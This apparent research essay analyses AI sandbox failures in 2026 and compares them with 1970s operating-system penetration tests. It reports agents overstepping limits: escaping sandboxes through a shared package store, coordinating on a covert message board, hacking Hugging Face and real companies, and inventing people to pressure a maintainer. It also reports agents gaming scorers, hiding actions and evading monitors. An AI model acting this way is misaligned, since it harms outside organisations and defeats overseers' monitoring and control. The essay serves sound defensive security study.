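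The public record does not show whether any AI sandbox has been trusted on the basis of design review alone. OpenAI refers to its "existing security validation and red-teaming processes", and Anthropic had used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. Neither company says what those tests covered before July, so an outsider can't tell how much assurance they added. Anthropic seems to have relied on less than a design review for environments built by other firms. It admits that it had depended mainly on one safeguard, the environment's configuration, and it had not checked that configuration well enough to notice the error.

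### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave it to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI believed that the agents could not reach the internet or one another.

Artifactory undermined both beliefs. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for it, and they could leave files there as well as fetch them. On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an agent left a note asking others for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. They did this with the access they already had, without exploiting any flaw. Artifactory also had internet access so that it could download packages, and by 26 May agents had exploited a flaw to make it fetch other things for them.

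The containers had no direct internet connection, so a design reviewer who checked only for one would have been satisfied. A reviewer who also asked who else used Artifactory and what it could reach might have led OpenAI to withdraw the shared credentials earlier than July, when it did so. But those questions would not have revealed the flaws in Artifactory's code, several of which were unknown until the agents found them.

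OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In late May an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had identified.

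OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the June responders had identified it. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents reached the internet again, and they soon had a new message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined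 the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many could already produce the right answer by a shortcut, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

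Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster the same day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, 12 days after they had regained access to the internet.

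OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the test is generous because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor. In October 2026 METR reported, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that two researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring OpenAI was using in July.

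Monitoring also depends on an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues provide independent evidence of what the agents did, but they did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. They also did not examine its planned repairs, so their findings do not show whether the new sandbox is sound.

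### The tests run by Irregular

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have had internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

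All three incidents involved environments from Irregular, which tests unreleased models for several AI companies. Claude's tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a simulated machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

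Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the access unintentional but adds that realistic tests sometimes need the internet. The firm now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers. Finding this fault would not have required an expert attack. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every path to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped expose it.

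In the most serious incident, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Irregular had checked for such overlaps when it chose the name, but missed this one. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another incident, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

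Anthropic at first took some comfort from the fact that the newest of the three models had stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. It changed its view in September after a longer investigation. When Anthropic reran the newest model from points in the original transcript, it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5, which had released the harmful software, kept attacking even when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

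These results show that a model's good behaviour is a poor substitute for a closed connection. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run has finished, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor rated its actions as doing no real harm. Other new monitors, which can block an action before the model carries it out, reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

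Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify, before every evaluation, that the sandbox has no internet connection unless the test requires one. It then wants the model under test to examine the configuration for weaknesses and try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers are also asked to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a way around it. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds. Testers who follow these rules will have reviewed the configuration, attacked the sandbox and monitored its use, whereas Anthropic previously relied mostly on a belief about how someone else had set up the sandbox.

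Irregular's other customers had the same problem. OpenAI learned from the firm on 29 July that its models had reached the internet during a test and exploited a real website, but stressed that they had not made a sophisticated escape (OpenAI, 2026). Meta reported that one of its models had breached a company. In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had got into the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

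### The AI Security Institute's test

No barrier failed in the AISI case. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

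In 10 of the 122 runs, however, agents took 19 actions against outside people and organisations without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

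AISI had not expected agents to use the internet against real people, and had not told them to avoid doing so. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Similarly, the Multics developers lifted a restriction before checking all the code that relied on it. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when their instructions were correct.

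A penetration test of AISI's virtual machines could have succeeded completely without revealing this problem. A design review would have been more likely to find it, because internet access was part of the exercise's plan and a reviewer could have questioned it. AISI has now decided that anyone who wants to give agents internet access must justify it each time.

AISI noticed the problem fairly quickly. On the morning of 28 July its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. It plans to add live monitoring that can block an agent's actions.

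### How the failures came to light

The time it took to discover each problem varied from almost nothing to about seven months.

| Case | First known activity | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI, at about the same time | Little or none, but the runs continued |
| OpenAI's agents run commands at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 9 days for OpenAI |
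| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | Anthropic, searching old transcripts on 24 July | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July | 3 days |

The longest delays occurred when nobody was looking for incidents. Anthropic found its first three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and that search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious. In OpenAI's case, people noticed the warning signs in May and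 June but did not act on them in time.

One incident is enough to disprove an assumption, such as that agents can't reach the internet, however many other runs went well. But the incidents cannot show how often AI sandboxes fail, because nobody has published how many sandboxes there are or how many of them someone has seriously tried to break.

The rates that the companies give measure how often an agent attacked a real target, not how often the sandbox failed. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A run in which the connection was open but Claude solved the exercise without using it would count as harmless, even though the sandbox had failed.

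A reader also cannot simply add up the companies' reports, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, and their disclosures may reflect one mistake by that firm. Irregular says that the disclosures all stem from one issue in one test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular has not published a total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that an outsider could not disprove anything in Irregular's account.

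Other incidents may never become public. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Google knew about its three cases in July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said it had not thought they warranted disclosure.

The known cases also come from an unusual kind of test, in which people told capable models to hack and removed the usual safeguards. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would escape its sandbox. Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations, which included other kinds of test, and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach something outside. It did find that its staff had set up several sandboxes wrongly and that models had exploited the mistakes.

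## How far the 1970s results carry over to AI sandboxes

Nobody has published enough about AI sandboxes to show how often they fail. Anyone who has to judge a sandbox from its design must therefore reason from other systems, and the operating systems of the 1970s are an obvious comparison. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI sandbox is the same kind of boundary as the protection in an operating system.
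2. A design review examines only the upper layers of that boundary, its rules and its specification.
3. Many known flaws were in lower layers, or entered the system after its designers had finished.
4. The program inside the sandbox may search for flaws as well as a tiger team could.

If all four premises are true, a favourable design review on its own justifies little confidence. This wording is a reconstruction, because writers on AI containment have usually defended one premise at a time. The second premise is close to a definition, and people can reasonably dispute the other three.

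### Is a sandbox like an operating system?

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) traces the comparison to Roman Yampolskiy, who extended Lampson's confinement problem to AI in 2012. Many more writers took it up once agents were in wide use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, so the controls around it must withstand anything it sends them, just as an operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program. These writers mostly borrowed the principles of the 1970s, such as the reference monitor, and said less about the results of the penetration tests.

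The 1970s results apply only to agents with an enforced boundary, which some agents lack. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares an agent's tools to an operating system's system calls, but notes that an operating system enforces its limits from a layer below the user's program. In many agents built like the open-source OpenClaw, the model, its tools, its memory and its file access all have the same level of trust, and the rules may be only written instructions. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), such instructions can't serve as a reference monitor, because they reach the model in the same input as the untrusted text they are meant to control. Agents without an enforced boundary are presumably less secure than those with one.

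Even when a boundary is enforced, someone has to choose its rules, and this is harder for an agent than for an Android app. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's user describes a task in ordinary language and may change it halfway through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The sandbox let Claude contact Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them to work. Hidden instructions in a file could therefore make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers without breaking the sandbox's rules.

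Schroeder de Witt sees a further difference in covert channels. He accepts that narrowing a channel, as Lampson proposed, limits how much information leaks, but argues that it may not limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact in a file rather than a random fragment, whereas two capable agents may both recognise which fact matters most without discussing it. If that fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone has a particular illness, a single bit is enough to reveal it. Narrowing the channel still limits the harm when the harm depends on leaking a large part of the record. His argument is theoretical, but it suggests that an agent can be harder to confine than the programs Lampson had in mind.

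A sandbox can be easier to secure than a time-sharing system because much less has to work correctly. A time-sharing system had to let many people store and exchange files for years, whereas a sandbox can hold one agent for one task, with no network, and its operator can delete it afterwards. This advantage shrinks with every shared service the operator adds. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out through a package store that they all used.

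### Smaller and better-tested layers

Developers of modern sandboxes can also object that they use much better parts. Anthropic relies on hypervisors (the modern name for virtual machine monitors), gVisor, which stands between a container and the host's operating system, and seccomp, which restricts the requests a program can make to Linux. It says that skilled attackers were testing gVisor and seccomp long before AI agents existed, and that all three have been dependable in its products. The part that failed in the Cowork case was a proxy that Anthropic had written itself to filter network traffic. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it had no obvious reason to blame its own code unfairly.

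Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, were less impressed by well-known products. They searched a public vulnerability database and found that a critical flaw had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked. Flaws were still being found at a rate that suggested many more remained. The two accounts are compatible. People keep finding flaws in a product that is under constant attack, and each repair makes the next flaw harder to find, but an attacker who finds a flaw first can use it until it is repaired.

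Modern layers are not always smaller, either. Karger and Schell noted in 2002 that the NSA's security module for Linux, with its example policy, was more than two and a half times the size of all of ring 0 in 1973 Multics. That comparison excluded Linux itself, which ordinary containers depend on.

The objection holds for the best-tested layers, which warrant more trust than an operating system of 1972. That trust is based on the attacks they have withstood, which is a different kind of evidence from a design review. A sandbox also includes settings, proxies and shared services that are often new and specific to one company. The failures of 2026 began in parts like these, so a reviewer should not treat the hypervisor's good record as evidence that everything connected to it is secure.

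Developers can also narrow the gap between a design and the running system. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent and each tool in its own compartment on the verified seL4 kernel. Software builds the system from a single description that lists every compartment and every permitted connection, and nothing can change the connections once the machine has started. A reviewer of this description is reading the rules that the kernel will enforce, so the second premise is weaker for a system like this. The reviewer can also examine a whole team of agents together and find dangerous combinations that checking each agent alone would miss.

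In Alhindi's tests, hostile instructions hidden in an agent's data led to a harmful action in 48 per cent of attempts without these limits and 7 per cent with them. When the attacker controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73 per cent of attacks. Alhindi did not try to break the kernel itself, and accepts that it can't prevent harmful actions that the agent is permitted to take, such as approving a false invoice when it has the right to approve invoices.

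### A biased sample of flaws

The known flaws of the 1970s are a poor guide to how likely a new sandbox is to have a flaw, because neither the published attacks nor the catalogues are representative samples.

The third premise requires only that flaws below the design level are common in systems whose designs have passed review, not that we know the failure rate. The catalogues leave out design flaws that reviewers caught before release, but this bias does not weaken the premise, because a customer who has a favourable review is interested only in the flaws that remain.

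Recent attacks on AI agents are better evidence against the premise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven, and in every one, information could flow where it should not have. Several of these flaws were visible in the rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but a careful reader of the list of exempt commands could have noticed that one of them could leak data as a side effect. The paper traces OpenAI's July incident to similar gaps around the package store.

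Agent systems therefore have many flaws for reviewers to find, as IBM's early mainframes did. That is a good reason to review them and to take an unfavourable review seriously. A favourable review is still weak evidence of security, because the package store also had flaws in its code that no description would have revealed.

### How well a model can search

The fourth premise was speculative when Babcock and colleagues wrote, but the evidence now comes from models that anyone can test. The researchers assumed a future AI with at least human ability, and warned that no existing sandbox was likely to hold one smarter than people.

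Marchand and colleagues gave models 18 escape tasks, each in a container to which the researchers had added a known kind of weakness. They told the models to escape but didn't tell them which weakness was present. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in about half of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task, though it had a budget up to 40 times as large. Many of the earlier attempts cost around a dollar. Anderson's panel had put the cost of a break-in at up to $3,000, but that figure was for a flaw that nobody had planted.

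The test was easier than a real attack because the flaws were planted and nobody was monitoring the containers. But the models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, two of them using default login credentials left in the virtual machine around the container. OpenAI's agents had likewise exploited unknown flaws in the package store. The premise seems to hold for the strongest current models but seems doubtful for small ones, which did much worse on the harder tasks.

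### A model with no wish to escape

A model that can escape its sandbox may have no reason to try. Developers train models to behave well, and most runs end without trouble. This is similar to the benign environment of the 1970s, except that developers rely on training and behavioural tests instead of security clearances.

The incidents show that an agent may break out of a sandbox for reasons other than seeking freedom. Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape one to complete a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how a program would score their work. Wijk and colleagues report that within four hours the agents had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the set of tasks, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents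 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some involved sandbox escapes or attempts to hide what the agent had done.

An obedient agent can also carry out an attacker's instructions. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that looked routine but included sending secret login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. A security clearance would not have prevented this, because the instructions came from Claude's own user.

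Good behaviour reduces the risk, but it has to be extremely reliable when a developer runs agents in large numbers. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox in one run in 10,000, and runs are independent, the developer should expect about ten attempts in 100,000 runs. The chance of no attempts is less than one in 20,000. The Pentagon, by contrast, had few enough Multics users to investigate each one.

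### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to search the source code for flaws before the agent does, and they can repair what they find. This gives them an advantage over the defenders in the tiger-team tests, who usually learned of a flaw only after someone had used it.

Schroeder de Witt doubts that better models help both sides equally. A more capable overseer is better at interpreting messages and closing channels, but more capable agents are better at disguising their messages and choosing what to leak. His argument is about secret communication and doesn't show who will find an ordinary software flaw first.

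For ordinary flaws, the outcome probably depends on whether the defender's search is at least as good as the agent's. This is a problem for a developer testing its newest model, because the model it wants to confine is also its best searcher. The developer can ask that model to look for weaknesses under supervision, as Anthropic now does, but the model might not report everything it finds. The size of the search also matters. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose steadily as they let models work for longer, and they warned that a failure on a small budget does not rule out a flaw. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, far more effort than most developers would put into checking a sandbox beforehand. If last year's model found no flaws in a sandbox, that is weak evidence that the sandbox will hold this year's model.

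None of this rescues design review, because a developer who sets a model to attack the sandbox is carrying out a penetration test.

### Layers and monitoring

Babcock and colleagues did not expect any single barrier to hold, so they recommended layers of different kinds that one flaw could not defeat together. They also recommended "tripwires" that shut the AI down if it behaves suspiciously. In 1980, Walker had called this kind of defense in depth the standard approach to security. Babcock and colleagues also wanted many independent experts to review a sandbox over a long period, and they regarded containment as a way to test an AI safely until developers had made it trustworthy.

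Layers help most when they fail independently. Marchand and colleagues ran each container inside a virtual machine, but default credentials let models log in to the virtual machine without using the weakness planted in the container. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018) had warned, without offering an experiment, that containment mechanisms designed separately could leave this kind of gap between them. Karger and Schell were harsher, listing "defense in depth" among the names under which vendors marketed ineffective products.

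Monitoring also had early critics. A fence delays an intruder until a guard arrives. Walker warned that computer defenses would not always do this, because someone who knows of a flaw can use it quickly, repeatedly and with little risk of detection. Karger and Schell added that a professional intruder rehearses on a duplicate machine, so the real attack produces only one odd event to detect before the intruder erases the evidence.

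An AI agent usually has no copy of its sandbox to practise on, and its first attempts can be clumsy. In the longer tests by Marchand and colleagues, Mythos Preview failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding, apparently because the model's own attack had crashed it. A crash should alert anyone monitoring the sandbox. Defenders lose this advantage if agents in separate runs can share what they learn, as OpenAI's did on their message board.

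Isolation can make monitoring harder. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software could not see inside the virtual machine that confined Claude Cowork. *Airlock* (2026) proposes giving each agent's virtual machine a partner that handles all its network traffic and storage and keeps records that an intruder can't alter, even after compromising the partner. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that if the monitor is another language model, it still has to read text that the agent controls.

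A layered and monitored sandbox deserves more confidence than a single unmonitored barrier. But layers and monitors can also have flaws in their design or implementation, and a reviewer who reads that alerts will go to a security team still doesn't know how the team will respond. OpenAI's staff, for example, received an alert in June and let the run continue.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Let *c* be the chance that a check would find an exploitable flaw if the sandbox had one. If the check finds nothing, then

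odds of a flaw afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the chance of an exploitable flaw starts at 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. If a design review that would catch the flaw 30 per cent of the time finds nothing, the odds fall to 6.3 to 1, or 86 per cent. If instead a penetration test that would catch it 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, or 64 per cent. The first row of the table shows these results, and the other rows start from lower chances.

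| Chance of a flaw beforehand | After a clean design review | After a clean penetration test | After both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 3% |

The starting figure of 90 per cent loosely reflects the 1970s, when capable people broke into nearly every commercial system they kept attacking. A simple sandbox made of well-tested parts might belong in a row with a lower starting figure. The 30 per cent for a design review is roughly the result if 22 in 50 flaws arise in the design, as in Landwehr's catalogue, and reviewers catch two-thirds of those. The 80 per cent for a test is a guess, and probably too high for a short test.

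The design review is weak whatever the exact figure. To bring the chance of a flaw down from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, a check would have to catch almost 99 per cent of flaws, and no historical evidence suggests that reading a design can do that.

The independence of the review and the test matters more. The chance after both stays at 64 per cent if the review catches only flaws that the test would also catch, but falls below 56 per cent if the two tend to catch different flaws. The Multics evaluation of the 1980s suggests that they do tend to catch different flaws, since reading the documents revealed missing features and attacking the system revealed coding errors.

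A trap door with a secret trigger needs a separate calculation. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has planted one. A penetration test has practically no chance of finding it, so *c* is close to zero and a clean test leaves the chance of a trap door at 5 per cent. Three more clean tests as good as the first, if all were independent, would reduce the chance of an ordinary flaw from 56 per cent to about 1 per cent but leave the chance of a trap door at 5 per cent.
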